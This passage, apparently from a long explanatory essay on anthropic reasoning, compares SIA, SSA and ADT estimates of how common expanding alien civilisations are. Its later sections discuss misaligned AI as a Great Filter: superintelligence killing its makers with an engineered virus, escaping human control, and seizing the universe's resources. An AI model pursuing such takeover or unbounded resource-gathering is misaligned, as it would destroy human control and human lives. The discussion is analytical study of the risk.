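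The effect on speed is even stronger. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed. Under SIA, the lower speed becomes 0.9³/0.1³ = 729 times as likely as the higher one, a probability of 99.9%.

A search of the sky that found nobody would undo some or all of this. At a tenth of light speed, we should expect 999 visible expanders, so finding none would be a surprise. If a search would detect a fraction *φ* of the visible expanders and finds none, then

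*P*(*v*) → *P*(*v*)/[*v*³ + *φ*(1 − *v*³)]

| Share of visible expanders a search would detect | Probability of the lower speed after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

A perfect search therefore cancels the effect of SIA on speed and restores the original 50%. Unlike the empty sky in the grabby model, it doesn't favour fast expansion, because Olson and Ord allow that expanders may be rare.

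No search result changes the estimate of *q*, even if the search finds some expanding civilisations. A search measures how many civilisations expand, and a low number could mean that few reach our stage or that few of those expand. The estimate would recover only if humanity began to expand, because the likelihood of that is *q*, which cancels the factor of 1/*q*. That evidence would come too late to help humanity plan for the danger.

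Olson and Ord regard the speed result as a test of SIA that humans could soon carry out. They predicted that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop spacecraft that travel at 20% of light speed, would run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds proved practical, they would also have reason to doubt their conclusion about human survival, which rests on the same argument.

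The strength of this test depends on *φ*, which they leave open for current telescopes. If astronomers would have detected half of the visible expanders by now, the person from the lectures should still assign a 37% chance to expansion at 90% of light speed being practical. Finding that it is practical would then be only weak evidence against SIA.

### A filter ahead of us

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, had already argued, without any model of intergalactic travel, that SIA places much of the Great Filter ahead of us, which is a bad sign for humanity's future. Hanson (2010), in *Very Bad News*, explains the argument with three possible worlds, each containing three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third.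 If the worlds were equally likely beforehand, SIA gives the late filter a probability of 3/5.

The shift is much larger with more realistic numbers. Suppose we know from the silent sky that only 1 planet in 10²⁰ produces an expanding civilisation. If the whole filter is behind us, 1 planet in 10²⁰ reaches our stage. If half of it, measured in orders of magnitude, is still ahead, 1 planet in 10¹⁰ reaches our stage and 1 in 10¹⁰ of the resulting civilisations expands. SIA favours the second possibility by 10 billion to 1. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson calculates that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, again in orders of magnitude, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation.

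Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the ordinary Doomsday argument. Exactly one person has your place in the order of human births whether humanity dies out soon or lasts for a million years, so SIA gives no extra reason to expect early extinction. But the number of civilisations at our stage depends on where the filter is, and Hanson wrote that Grace's argument had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity. An AI that killed its makers and then expanded would not count as part of the filter, so Grace's argument gives no extra reason to fear such an AI.

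Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), examines whether rejecting SIA would avoid the conclusion that the future filter is larger. Her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, explains that full non-indexical conditioning gives much the same answer as SIA. This is Neal's method of weighting each world by the chance that somebody in it has exactly your experiences. Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes future people who have survived many of the dangers ahead, a larger future filter makes our stage more typical, and so more probable. If the class stops at our stage, the assumption has no direct implications for later steps.

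A late start could also explain why civilisations at our stage are common but none has reached us. If frequent gamma-ray bursts, for example, had held life back everywhere until recently, many civilisations could now be at our stage with no filter ahead. Finnveden guesses that SIA would favour such a theory by a factor of 10 to 100 if civilisations from a period of about 2 billion years around now ended up with nearly all of space. But he doubts that conditions changed that quickly across so many different kinds of galaxies.

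Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, object that Grace's argument counts only civilisations that evolved naturally. An expanding civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of civilisations like ours. Observers with our evidence would then be most common in worlds where some civilisation does expand. In Finnveden's example, a 1% chance that 1% of civilisations each run a billion such simulations gives an average of 100,000 simulated civilisations for every real one. SIA would then imply that we are almost certainly in a simulation, and would no longer give a strong reason to expect a late filter in the world outside it. However, Finnveden notes that copies of us outside any simulation could affect far more of the future, so a total utilitarian might still choose as if we were among them.

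### The presumptuous philosopher

All these results depend on SIA. The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which a philosopher uses it to put the odds at about a trillion to 1 in favour of the universe with more observers. An experimental result that was a million times more likely in the universe with fewer observers would only lower those odds to a million to 1.

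In an expansion model, SIA cannot favour ever more expanding civilisations, because too many would leave no room for us. But Olson points out that the philosopher's excessive confidence returns in a different form. If a prior is spread evenly over 100 factors of ten, SIA raises the combined probability of three of them from 3% to 99%. Biological evidence then has almost no effect on the estimate. If new evidence suggested that *f* was 10⁻⁴⁰, it would have to favour that value over one near 10⁻¹⁷ by about 10²³ to 1 to make the two equally credible.

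The same reasoning could settle other scientific questions without an experiment. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies it to the idea that life spreads between stars. If a universe where life spreads this way has a billion times as many civilisations, SIA implies that we probably live in such a universe. But the balance between the two effects weakens this argument too, because almost none of the extra civilisations could have expanded without crowding us out.

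Finnveden defends the inference by comparing it to looking at one particular planet and finding life there. Anyone would take that as evidence that life is common, and under SIA, our own existence is the same kind of evidence. The obvious objection is that we could have found no life on a planet chosen in advance, whereas no civilisation could observe its own absence.

Olson argues that the alternative, the self-sampling assumption, also has serious faults. It requires a reference class and a forecast of planet formation into the very distant future, and it can imply that harsher conditions in the early universe make other civilisations more likely to be visible today. Even so, he calls SIA the weakest link in his argument and says he would not be hugely surprised if some other rule suited cosmology better.

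Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) avoids the presumptuous philosopher's certainty about the facts. Finnveden favours it and uses SIA's weights only to guide decisions. Under ADT, a total utilitarian should act as if others will already hold 95% of the reachable universe, without having to believe it, because more copies of them make the same choice in crowded worlds. This reason doesn't apply to an average utilitarian.

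ADT and SIA can also differ over which civilisations to count. Suppose one theory says that every planet exactly like Earth is inhabited and no others are, while another says that every planet has a 50% chance of being inhabited. SIA favours the first theory by 2 to 1, because it makes our exact circumstances twice as common. A total utilitarian who uses ADT would give the second theory far more weight, because it implies many more civilisations that would reason as we do, even if their planets were different from ours.

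Neither method works well in an infinite universe, where every theory that allows life implies infinitely many copies of us. Finnveden does the calculations for a very large but finite region and assumes that the same advice holds however large the region becomes.

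## Cook's extended model: the same data under rival anthropic rules

Hanson and colleagues used reasoning close to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), while Finnveden, Olson and Ord relied on SIA or ADT. They also made different assumptions about planets, evolution and travel, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the anthropic rule. In a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook applies every rule to the same simulated worlds. Changing only the rule moves the answer from near certainty that other expanding civilisations exist to a strong expectation that Earth is alone in the observable universe.

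### Eight parameters and two observations

Eight numbers describe each possible world:

| Parameter | Meaning | Range before any evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of hard steps | 0 to 20, in three versions |
| *h* | Average time a hard step takes | 1 billion to 10²⁹ years per step |
| *d* | Total time taken by easier steps and delays | 0.1 to 4.5 billion years |
| *w* | Chance of passing every try-once step | Up to 100%, median about 4% |
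| *L* | Longest time any planet stays habitable | 5 to 20,000 billion years, mostly near the low end |
| *u* | Habitability of planets in the early universe, compared with today | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99 |
| *f* | Share of civilisations at our stage that expand | 1% to 100%, median about 50% |
| *v* | Expansion speed | 1% to 100% of light speed, median 50% |

A civilisation destroyed by its own AI still counts towards *f* if the AI goes on to expand.

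Cook uses three priors for the number of hard steps. The balanced prior gives roughly a 50% chance that, on average, less than one civilisation at our stage would ever arise in a volume the size of the observable universe. He chose it to resemble the estimates of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. The bullish prior assumes fewer hard steps, and so more civilisations, while the bearish prior assumes more steps.

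| Prior | Median number of hard steps | Chance of six or more | Chance that expanders' light already fills the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish | 0 | 0.07% | 44% |
| Balanced | 1 | 8% | 26% |
| Bearish | 3 | 26% | 16% |

The first six parameters determine how often civilisations reach our stage at each date. Olson's formula for growing spheres then uses *f* and *v* to work out how much space is still empty. Finally, the model counts civilisations like ours, meaning those that appear 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about a billion left.

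Cook runs the calculation with two versions of the Fermi observation. The weaker version is that Earth is not inside anyone's territory, and the stronger is that no expander is visible. He leans towards the stronger version because of the infrared search of 100,000 galaxies, but keeps the weaker one in case expanders hide or our telescopes have missed them. The results below use the stronger version unless stated otherwise.

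### What each rule counts

A simple case shows why the rules disagree. Suppose that two worlds, one sparse and one crowded, are equally likely beforehand. In both, every civilisation expands, and 1% of civilisations share our evidence about date and planet. Across a million regions, each the size of the affectable universe, the sparse world has only one civilisation, which fills one region. The crowded world has 40 civilisations in every region, and they divide it equally.

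| | Sparse world | Crowded world | Odds in favour of the crowded world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilisations with our evidence | 0.01 | 400,000 | 40 million to 1 (SIA) |
| Their share of all civilisations | 1% | 1% | Even (SSA) |
| Regions they settle | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million to 1 (ADT, total utilitarian) |
| Their share of all settled space | 1% | 1% | Even (ADT, average utilitarian) |

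Cook assumes that expanding civilisations create people in proportion to the space they hold. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, therefore cares about the total space that all copies of us will settle. This favours worlds with many copies of us, as SIA does, but less strongly, because each copy gets less space in a crowded world.

An average utilitarian cares how far our civilisation can shift the average welfare per head. In the crowded world, each civilisation holds only one 40-millionth of the settled space, so it can shift the average only that fraction as far as the lone civilisation in the sparse world can. But the crowded world has 40 million times as many copies of us making the same choice, so their combined effect on the average is the same in both worlds. SSA also gives the crowded world no extra weight for having more copies of us, because it too divides the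 number of copies by a total.

In the full model, each rule multiplies a world's prior probability by a weight. Let *C* be the number of civilisations like ours that actually appear, *T* the number of civilisations at our stage that ever appear, *V* the volume that a civilisation from Earth would hold on average, and *S* the share of all space that ends up settled. Cook's results for the chance that Earth is alone in the observable universe are:

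| Rule | Weight | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | *C* | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | *fCV* | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, civilisations at our stage | *C*/*T* | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | *C*/*S* | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | *fCV*/*S* | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The two ADT rows are not probabilities but the share of a utilitarian's concern that should go to worlds where Earth is alone.

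The SSA figures depend heavily on the prior. With the balanced prior, the chance of being alone starts at roughly 50%. Removing the 26% of worlds where expanders' light would already fill the sky raises it to about 68%. The rest of the rise to 85% comes from differences in how typical our date and planet would be in the worlds that remain. Under SIA and for a total utilitarian, the number of copies far outweighs the choice of prior. Cook also tried flat priors on all eight parameters and reached broadly the same conclusions.

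Simulated people barely change these results, even though they could outnumber everyone else. Bostrom estimated that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. At that rate, one part in 10¹⁷ of those resources could simulate a trillion people in one second, several times as many as have ever lived. Under every assumption Cook tried about how many such simulations expanders run, SIA gave at most a 0.2% chance that Earth is alone. The chance under SSA over all observers stayed between 85% and 89% with the balanced prior. If each civilisation spends a fixed share of its resources on simulating its own past, the number of simulated observers like us is proportional to *fCV*, and SIA gives the same answer as ADT does for a total utilitarian.

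### Two example worlds

Cook picks two worlds from a million random draws. The first is the draw that makes our evidence most likely under both SIA and SSA. The second is one that a total utilitarian using ADT should bet on.

| | Best fit to our evidence | A total utilitarian's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 billion years each | 8, averaging 23 billion years each |
| Potentially habitable rocky planets | 0.3% of those around Sun-like stars | 0.004% |
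| Civilisations that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expanders per volume of the observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | 80% | 85% |
| Earth's share of the affectable universe | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until an expander is visible | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

In the first world, other civilisations already hold 22% of space. Settlers from Earth could reach about half of the affectable universe without competition, but they lose about 99.8% of that to other civilisations. The low share of civilisations that expand is the effect that Grace, and later Olson and Ord, found under SIA.

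Under SSA, this crowded world fits the evidence best, but the chance that Earth is alone is still 85% because worlds that fit so well make up a small part of the prior. Each lonely world fits less well, but there are far more of them.

A total utilitarian gains by not fully following SIA, because each copy of us has more at stake in the second world. In the first world, a civilisation like ours has a 2.5% chance of expanding and, if it expands, would hold 0.1% of the affectable universe. In the second, it has a 90% chance and would hold 31%. Each copy's stake is therefore about 11,000 times as large in the second world, so a total utilitarian should bet on the first only if it contains over 11,000 times as many copies.

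Across all the simulated worlds, a total utilitarian should act as if about 40 expanders arise in each volume the size of the affectable universe. If they fill that volume, each gets 2.5% of it on average, not far from the 5% that Finnveden estimated for Earth. Maxime Riché later drew on Cook's model to estimate a recovery fraction of 84%.

### Planets of long-lived stars

The result under SSA also depends on whether advanced life can arise around stars that outlast the Sun. Orange dwarfs last 15 to 30 billion years, and red dwarfs up to 20 trillion. In one estimate Cook uses, red dwarfs have about 50 times as many rocky planets as brighter stars. But flares and a permanently dark side may make these planets unfit for life.

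In Cook's model, raising the limit on habitable lifetimes adds long-lived planets without changing the number of planets like Earth. Under SIA, only civilisations like ours count, so the extra planets matter only if they produce expanders that crowd us out. Under SSA, the extra planets can make our situation look very unusual. If they are common and nothing stops life there, the power law implies that nearly every civilisation should appear on one of them, long after today.

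Under SSA, two main explanations would make our situation less surprising. Either long-lived planets are unsuitable for advanced life, or expanding civilisations will soon take them, as Hanson and colleagues propose. Cook's main prior already favours short lifetimes, so the first explanation comes out much more probable.

He then tried a prior with a median limit of 500 billion years and a 0.3% chance that the limit is below 10 billion. SSA raised that 0.3% to 55%, and still gave a 58% chance that Earth is alone. When he used flat priors and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, that chance was 59% with the stronger observation and 40% with the weaker one. Cook writes in his summary that anyone certain such planets can support advanced life should expect other expanders in our future. These figures suggest that the conclusion also depends on how long the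 planets last and on whether we would have seen the expanders.

All the rules make it less likely that planets around red dwarfs are habitable, so astronomers may eventually be able to test this part of the model. If such planets turned out to be suitable for advanced life, the probability of other expanders would rise sharply under SSA. It would barely change under SIA, which already makes their existence almost certain.

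### The dispute with Hanson

Cook's 85% figure conflicts with the grabby model, in which other civilisations hold nearly half of space today. Both analyses use a form of SSA, so the choice between SSA and SIA cannot explain the difference. Cook argues that Hanson and colleagues change their reference class halfway through the argument.

They first estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left. On Cook's reading, this estimate compares humanity with observers on planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, and it does favour roughly three to eight steps. They then compare humanity with civilisations on planets of every habitable lifetime to argue that it is early.

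Cook objects that neither class supports both several hard steps and humanity being early. If the class includes only planets like Earth, several hard steps are plausible, but humanity is not particularly early. Star formation is ending, so all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years, which leaves less earliness for a deadline to explain. If the class includes all planets and some last very long, our appearance on a short-lived one is evidence against many hard steps.

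He illustrates the second case with equal numbers of two kinds of planet, habitable for 5 billion and 100 billion years. With one hard step, about 1 civilisation in 21 arises on a short-lived planet. That share falls to 1 in 401 with two steps and 1 in 64 million with six. If every number of steps is equally likely beforehand, and we then learn that humans appeared after 4.5 billion years on a short-lived planet, the probability of a single step rises to about 91% and the probability of more than two falls below 1%.

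Hanson replied in July 2022 with *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. He accepts the calculation but says it repeats his own point that, without a deadline, either hard steps are few or habitable lifetimes are short. The example contains no expanding civilisations, so it cannot be evidence against a deadline.

Cook's full model includes a deadline, but Hanson objects that its priors determine the result in advance. They give low medians for the number of hard steps and a median of about 10 billion years for the longest habitable lifetime, whereas Hanson puts the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years. An analysis that gives little probability to many steps or long lifetimes cannot show that the two are incompatible. Even with the wider prior on lifetimes, 60% of the final probability lies on worlds with less than one expander per volume of the observable universe, far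 too few to create a deadline.

Hanson also distinguishes two reasons why our short-lived planet is evidence against long planetary lifetimes. First, a higher limit on lifetimes adds more planets, which makes any particular planet less typical. This effect is modest, a factor of 10 for every hundredfold increase in the limit. Second, a planet's chance of producing a civilisation rises as a power of its lifetime. A planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce one if there is one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if there are two. Hanson argues that a deadline cancels this second, much larger effect, because the extra time comes after space is full.

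Cook has since answered that a deadline only weakens the argument. If planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and space fills up at 20 billion, a long-lived planet can still have 15 billion usable years, three times as many as Earth. With six hard steps, such a planet is 729 times as likely as Earth to produce a civilisation. The deadline also works only if the number of civilisations falls within a narrow range, because too few would never fill space in time and too many would have prevented us from existing. But Cook concedes that his prior ignored other reasons to expect more than three hard steps, such as the apparent difficulty of particular evolutionary transitions.

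After this exchange, the deadline remains a possible explanation of our date, but SSA does not require it. Hanson's complaint about the priors is fair, because the balanced prior gives only an 8% chance of six or more hard steps, which the grabby model treats as typical. The run with long lifetimes addresses part of this complaint, and in that run SSA still gives a probability of more than half that Earth is alone. But the run kept the balanced prior on hard steps, so one that also allowed many steps would be a better test.

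Cook uses Olson's formula instead of simulating civilisations that block one another. Hanson also suspects that this treats their territories as more independent than they are, but he doubts that the error is large.

### Conflict and trade

All these weights depend on the assumption that expanding civilisations keep what they settle and otherwise ignore one another. Cook adds two simple models to show how contact between them could change a utilitarian's bet.

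In the conflict model, there is a probability *p* that civilisations leave each other alone. Otherwise, all those in our affectable universe fight for the whole of it. The winner gets *M*, the volume it would have reached with nobody else there, and the others lose everything. A civilisation's chance of winning is proportional to the volume it holds, so for each copy of us that expands, the amount at stake is

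*pV* + (1 − *p*) × (*V*/*S*) × *M*

War wastes space because even the winner cannot reach everything the losers had settled. Cook concludes that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if there are no other expanders in our future.

But the formula seems to exaggerate this effect. *V*/*S* is meant to be the chance of winning, where *S* is the settled share of space averaged over the whole universe. When civilisations are very rare, *S* is close to zero, so *V*/*S* can be far greater than 1. This inflates the weight of the worlds that the result favours.

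If the chance is capped at 1, a lone civilisation gets *M* whether or not others would have been warlike. In a crowded world where nearly all space is settled, certain war multiplies the stakes by about *M*, measured as a share of the affectable universe. *M* is about a half if civilisations expand at 80% of light speed and an eighth at 50%. The total utilitarian's 0.2% would then rise only to about 0.4% or 1.6%, so even certain war would not reverse the bet unless expansion was much slower.

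The trade model concerns average utilitarians. Suppose a civilisation could use some resources to improve a million lives by a given amount, or offer those resources to a neighbour that would improve *x* million lives by the same amount in return. Any trade with *x* above 1 is worth making. Such trades could exist because civilisations want different things, and one may need few resources to provide what another values highly.

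Cook assumes that the share of settled space offering a return of at least *x* is e^(−*kx*), where a smaller *k* means better trades.

| *k* | Space offering a worthwhile trade | Space offering at least double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

Without trade, an average utilitarian's influence shrinks as others take more space. If trades are good enough, some of the neighbours' resources also serve the average utilitarian's aims, so crowded worlds carry more weight in the decision. Cook finds that an average utilitarian who expects high returns from trade should act as if there are many other expanders, as a total utilitarian already does. Nobody has evidence about the value of *k*, so the model shows only that the average utilitarian's 89% could be reversed.

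Cook prefers ADT to the probability rules and finds total utilitarianism more appealing in a finite world. But the universe may be infinite, in which case adding up all welfare can't rank one act above another. Some of the proposed repairs look more like average utilitarianism. Even under those repairs, the possibility of trade gives him a reason to plan for other expanders.

Any meeting with another civilisation is probably hundreds of millions of years away, so Cook expects people today to influence it mainly through how they design artificial general intelligence. If such a system's values and commitments become fixed early, its designers might be able to make it less likely to fight other civilisations much later.

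### Contact in the next thousand years

The model gives a negligible chance of contact on a human timescale, even under SIA. In the first example world, light from a new expander has about a 1 in 20 million chance of reaching Earth in the next hundred years, or about 1 in 2 million over a thousand years at the same rate.

Expanders are nearest and most numerous in Cook's model under SIA, the bullish prior and the assumption that they hide. Even then, Cook's median estimate of the chance that one arrives within a thousand years is about 2.5 in a million. That is two or three arrivals per billion years, which is rapid on a cosmic scale.

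These figures cover only expanders whose light has yet to reach Earth. They exclude any whose light already reaches us unnoticed, and Cook thinks better telescopes are more likely to lead to a discovery than newly arriving light. He cites a rough estimate by Barnett (2022) of a 0.1% to 0.2% chance that searching for alien signals will directly cause human extinction within a thousand years. In a world like the first example, a risk that large would have to come from signals already reaching us, or from civilisations that transmit without expanding, rather than from expanders whose light has yet to arrive.

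## Misaligned AI as a barrier to expansion or as the one that expands

In Cook's model, a civilisation that loses control of its AI still counts as expanding if the AI settles space. Other researchers assume instead that AI is the reason no civilisation expands. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes AI as an explanation for why we have not detected other civilisations.

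### Garrett's argument

Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, assumes that technological civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early on. He argues that AI becomes superintelligent and destroys the civilisation before it settles a second planet. A typical civilisation would therefore send out radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years.

In the Drake equation, Garrett takes the three factors for stars and planets to multiply to about 0.1 per year. For life, intelligence and technology together he uses another 0.1, which he describes as optimistic. That leaves

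*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*

or one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time if *L* is 100 to 200 years. Radio searches would then have almost nobody to find.

This agreement with the searches is weak support, because much longer lifetimes also fit. If *L* were a million years, there would be 10,000 civilisations, or one for every 10 million stars. A search of 1,000 stars would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. Garrett also notes that biologists suggest far lower values for the life factors. If they are right, the galaxy could be almost empty even if AI does not shorten civilisations' lifetimes.

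Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. He sees AI as mainly a problem of computation, where progress can speed up as AI improves itself. Settling other planets is harder to speed up because it depends on energy, materials and human bodies.

By October 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence or a self-sustaining space settlement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies developing AI, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to gain almost unimaginable power from it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. If Newport is right, superintelligence may be further off than Garrett expects, but Garrett's premise still holds as long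 as a self-sustaining settlement takes even longer.

The premise is plausible for Earth, but it can explain an empty galaxy only if it holds nearly everywhere. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation per century, or 50 million over the past 5 billion years if the rate was constant. If 1 in 1,000 had a habitable neighbouring planet and settled it before developing AI, 50,000 civilisations would have been exceptions.

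A second planet may not offer much protection from misaligned AI. Garrett expects that if AI destroyed one settlement, others could survive and learn from the failure. In the comments on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), one reader objects that superintelligent machines would reach any colony before humans did, because they can withstand greater acceleration. If so, settling other planets before developing superintelligent AI would make little difference.

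Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Automated weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war before anyone builds a superintelligence. Or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

Neither outcome is certain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an "alignment survival story", in which people align extremely powerful AI with human values, so it does not destroy humanity. They doubt that this will work, partly because AI systems may form goals that conflict with ours. But if alignment worked for only 1 in 1,000 of Garrett's 50 million civilisations, 50,000 of them would have had an aligned superintelligence.

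### An AI that outlives its makers

If a superintelligence kills its makers with a virus, their radio transmitters may fall silent, but the AI still has their factories, launch sites and knowledge. Hanson remarked in a blog post that an unfriendly superintelligence cannot explain why we see no alien civilisations, because it should be visible itself. Lewis developed this remark into a full argument in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*: an AI that spreads through space is itself the kind of lasting, expanding life that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent.

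Lewis concludes that two common beliefs conflict. One is that many civilisations reach our stage and then disappear, and the other is that expanding AI is the main danger they face. If both were true, we would see such AI or would never have existed. If expanding AI is the main danger, then few civilisations can have reached our stage. AI could still be a serious danger to Earth in that case. Lewis gives the example of intelligent life arising on 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰ and then having only a 1 in 10 chance of getting through the development of AI safely.

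Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the lack of any galaxy-wide civilisation as further evidence of a filter that acts within a few centuries. But this lack would also fit a filter that acted before life began, and it supports AI as the filter only if something usually stops the AI from spreading too.

As with patchy settlement, even rare exceptions would undermine the explanation. If 1 in a million of the 50 million civilisations left behind an AI that expanded, there would have been about 50 such AIs in our galaxy. Even if each civilisation had only a 1 in 17 million chance of producing an expander, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be only about 5%.

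A disaster that leaves no successor avoids this problem. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers civilisations where many people could release a deadly pathogen. If a million people each have a 1 in a billion chance of doing so per year, half of all civilisations die within about 700 years, and only 1 in 10²⁴ lasts 56,000 years. But about 82% would still be alive after 200 years, and reducing the survivors to 1 in 17 million would take about 17,000 years, so civilisations that spread to other stars sooner might escape.

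For AI to be the filter, nearly every AI that destroys its makers must also fail to expand. This could happen in three ways:

- The AI is destroyed along with its makers, as in Garrett's nuclear war.
- It survives but has no lasting goals, so it eventually stops working or never starts anything new.
- It has lasting goals but stays at home.

Nuclear war is the simplest of these, because it does not require superintelligence. But survivors could rebuild over thousands of years and try again, so wars would have to wipe out or permanently cripple almost every civilisation.

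A single cause, some feature of all advanced AI, might also keep every civilisation at home, however many there were. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisations are so rare that none has ever arisen near us. If they are common, suppose there is a 5% chance that a universal cause stops every AI from spreading, and that otherwise at least one expander would have reached Earth. The universal cause then has a 2.5% probability before we consider the evidence. We see no sign that an expander has reached Earth, which rules out the remaining 47.5% and raises the probability of the universal cause to about 5% and of rarity to about 95%. This evidence makes Garrett's explanation more likely, but someone who found it unlikely beforehand should still find it unlikely.

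Telescopes could provide evidence about when the filter acts. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra explain in a 2026 review, titled *The Great Filter* like Hanson's essay, that if the filter lies ahead of us, signs of simple life should be abundant. Signs of technology would be rare, and rarer the sooner the filter acts after our stage. Many inhabited planets with no visible technology would fit Garrett's view better than a lifeless galaxy would, but they would also fit a filter between simple life and intelligence.

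### Reasons to expand and reasons to stay home

The main reason to expect an AI to expand is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. An AI built to prove theorems could use more computers, and one built to protect a single object could use more defences. Either might therefore keep gathering resources even if its makers never gave it a goal related to space.

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* tested Lewis's argument with a limited goal: make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. An AI with this goal might artificially stimulate everyone's sense of pleasure, blow up the Sun and shut down. One reply was that an AI maximising its chance of success would still send out probes in case the Sun survived or aliens restored it. Even a tiny increase in certainty can justify launching probes if they need few resources.

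Another commenter objected that this applies only if the goal requires more energy and has no small, bounded condition for success. An AI that stops once success is likely enough has no reason to launch the probes. An AI whose goal requires living humans also has no reason to launch them if it has killed all humans and may not create more. The resource argument shows that expansion would be useful for many goals, but not that every AI would pursue its goal without limit. However, this would explain the silence only if nearly every AI had a reason to stop.

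In a related proposal, Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI would not expand, because humans go into space largely for prestige. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts this account of human motives but replies that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI might send out probes to preserve life or knowledge, reduce the risk of extinction or observe rare biospheres. The probes could be small archives or seed systems that are hard to detect. If they also left inhabited planets alone, they would fit both versions of the Fermi observation, and AI would not have prevented expansion.

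Some commenters on Lewis's argument suggested that AI might spread too fast for us to see. But another pointed out that speed would not explain why it has not already arrived. Fast-moving AI would set a deadline for new civilisations to appear, as in the grabby model, rather than act as a filter.

### Splitting the expansion parameter

These possibilities call for three categories. As before, *h* is the share of civilisations at our stage that expand with their own aims, and *m* is the share that produce a misaligned AI that expands. If *z* is the share that do neither, then

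*h* + *m* + *z* = 1

and Cook's parameter *f* is *h* + *m*.

This means *f* is not a survival rate, because a civilisation can survive without expanding, and one that dies can leave an expanding AI behind. If *f* is 50%, the survival rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if all the expanders were AIs that had killed their makers and every other civilisation had died out, and 100% if all the expanders were aligned and every other civilisation had survived without expanding.

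Suppose 60 of 100 civilisations lose control of their AI. Another 30 expand with their own aims, and the remaining 10 never expand. The table shows how the results depend on what the 60 AIs do.

| | No misaligned AI expands | Half expand | All expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion (*h*) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Misaligned expansion (*m*) | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| No expansion (*z*) | 70% | 40% | 10% |
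| Total that expand (*f*) | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Misaligned share of expanders | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Space still empty | 37% | 14% | 5% |

For the first column, the last row assumes that an average of one expander would have reached each point in space if none had blocked another. The averages for the other columns are then two and three. The same rate of AI disasters can therefore leave over a third of space empty or almost none of it.

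That comparison keeps the number of civilisations fixed, but nobody knows this number, and many models estimate it from how empty our surroundings are. If *f* triples, a third as many civilisations at our stage would produce the same number of expanders. A modeller who switched from the first column to the last could therefore keep the same estimate of how much space is taken, but misaligned AI would hold two thirds of it instead of none.

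These shares would change if aligned and misaligned expanders travelled at different speeds. In the middle column, equal numbers of each set out. If the misaligned ones travelled at 80% of light speed and the aligned ones at 40%, each misaligned sphere would have eight times the volume of an aligned one, ignoring the expansion of space. Misaligned AI would then hold about eight ninths of the settled volume, and probably more after accounting for collisions.

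### Grace's argument about AI

The SIA argument for a late filter also bears on whether misaligned AI prevents expansion or does the expanding. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace considers an AI that escapes human control and takes over the reachable universe. If Earth produced such an AI, the entire Great Filter would be behind us, and very few civilisations would reach our stage. SIA favours worlds where many do, so it counts against this future in proportion to the extra filter that must lie in our past.

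Grace argues that the silence is evidence against a misaligned AI expanding through space even without SIA, though weaker evidence than with it. A very large total filter is evidence for larger filters both behind and ahead of us, but a future AI could take over space only if there were almost no filter ahead.

Suppose three worlds are equally likely: one where most civilisations that expand are aligned, one where most are misaligned, and one where hardly any civilisation expands. Under SIA, Olson and Ord's formula divides each world's probability by the share of civilisations that expand there, then rescales the results to sum to one.

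| | Aligned expansion | Misaligned expansion | No expansion | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 50% | 1% | 49% | 1.9% |
| Second world | 1% | 50% | 49% | 1.9% |
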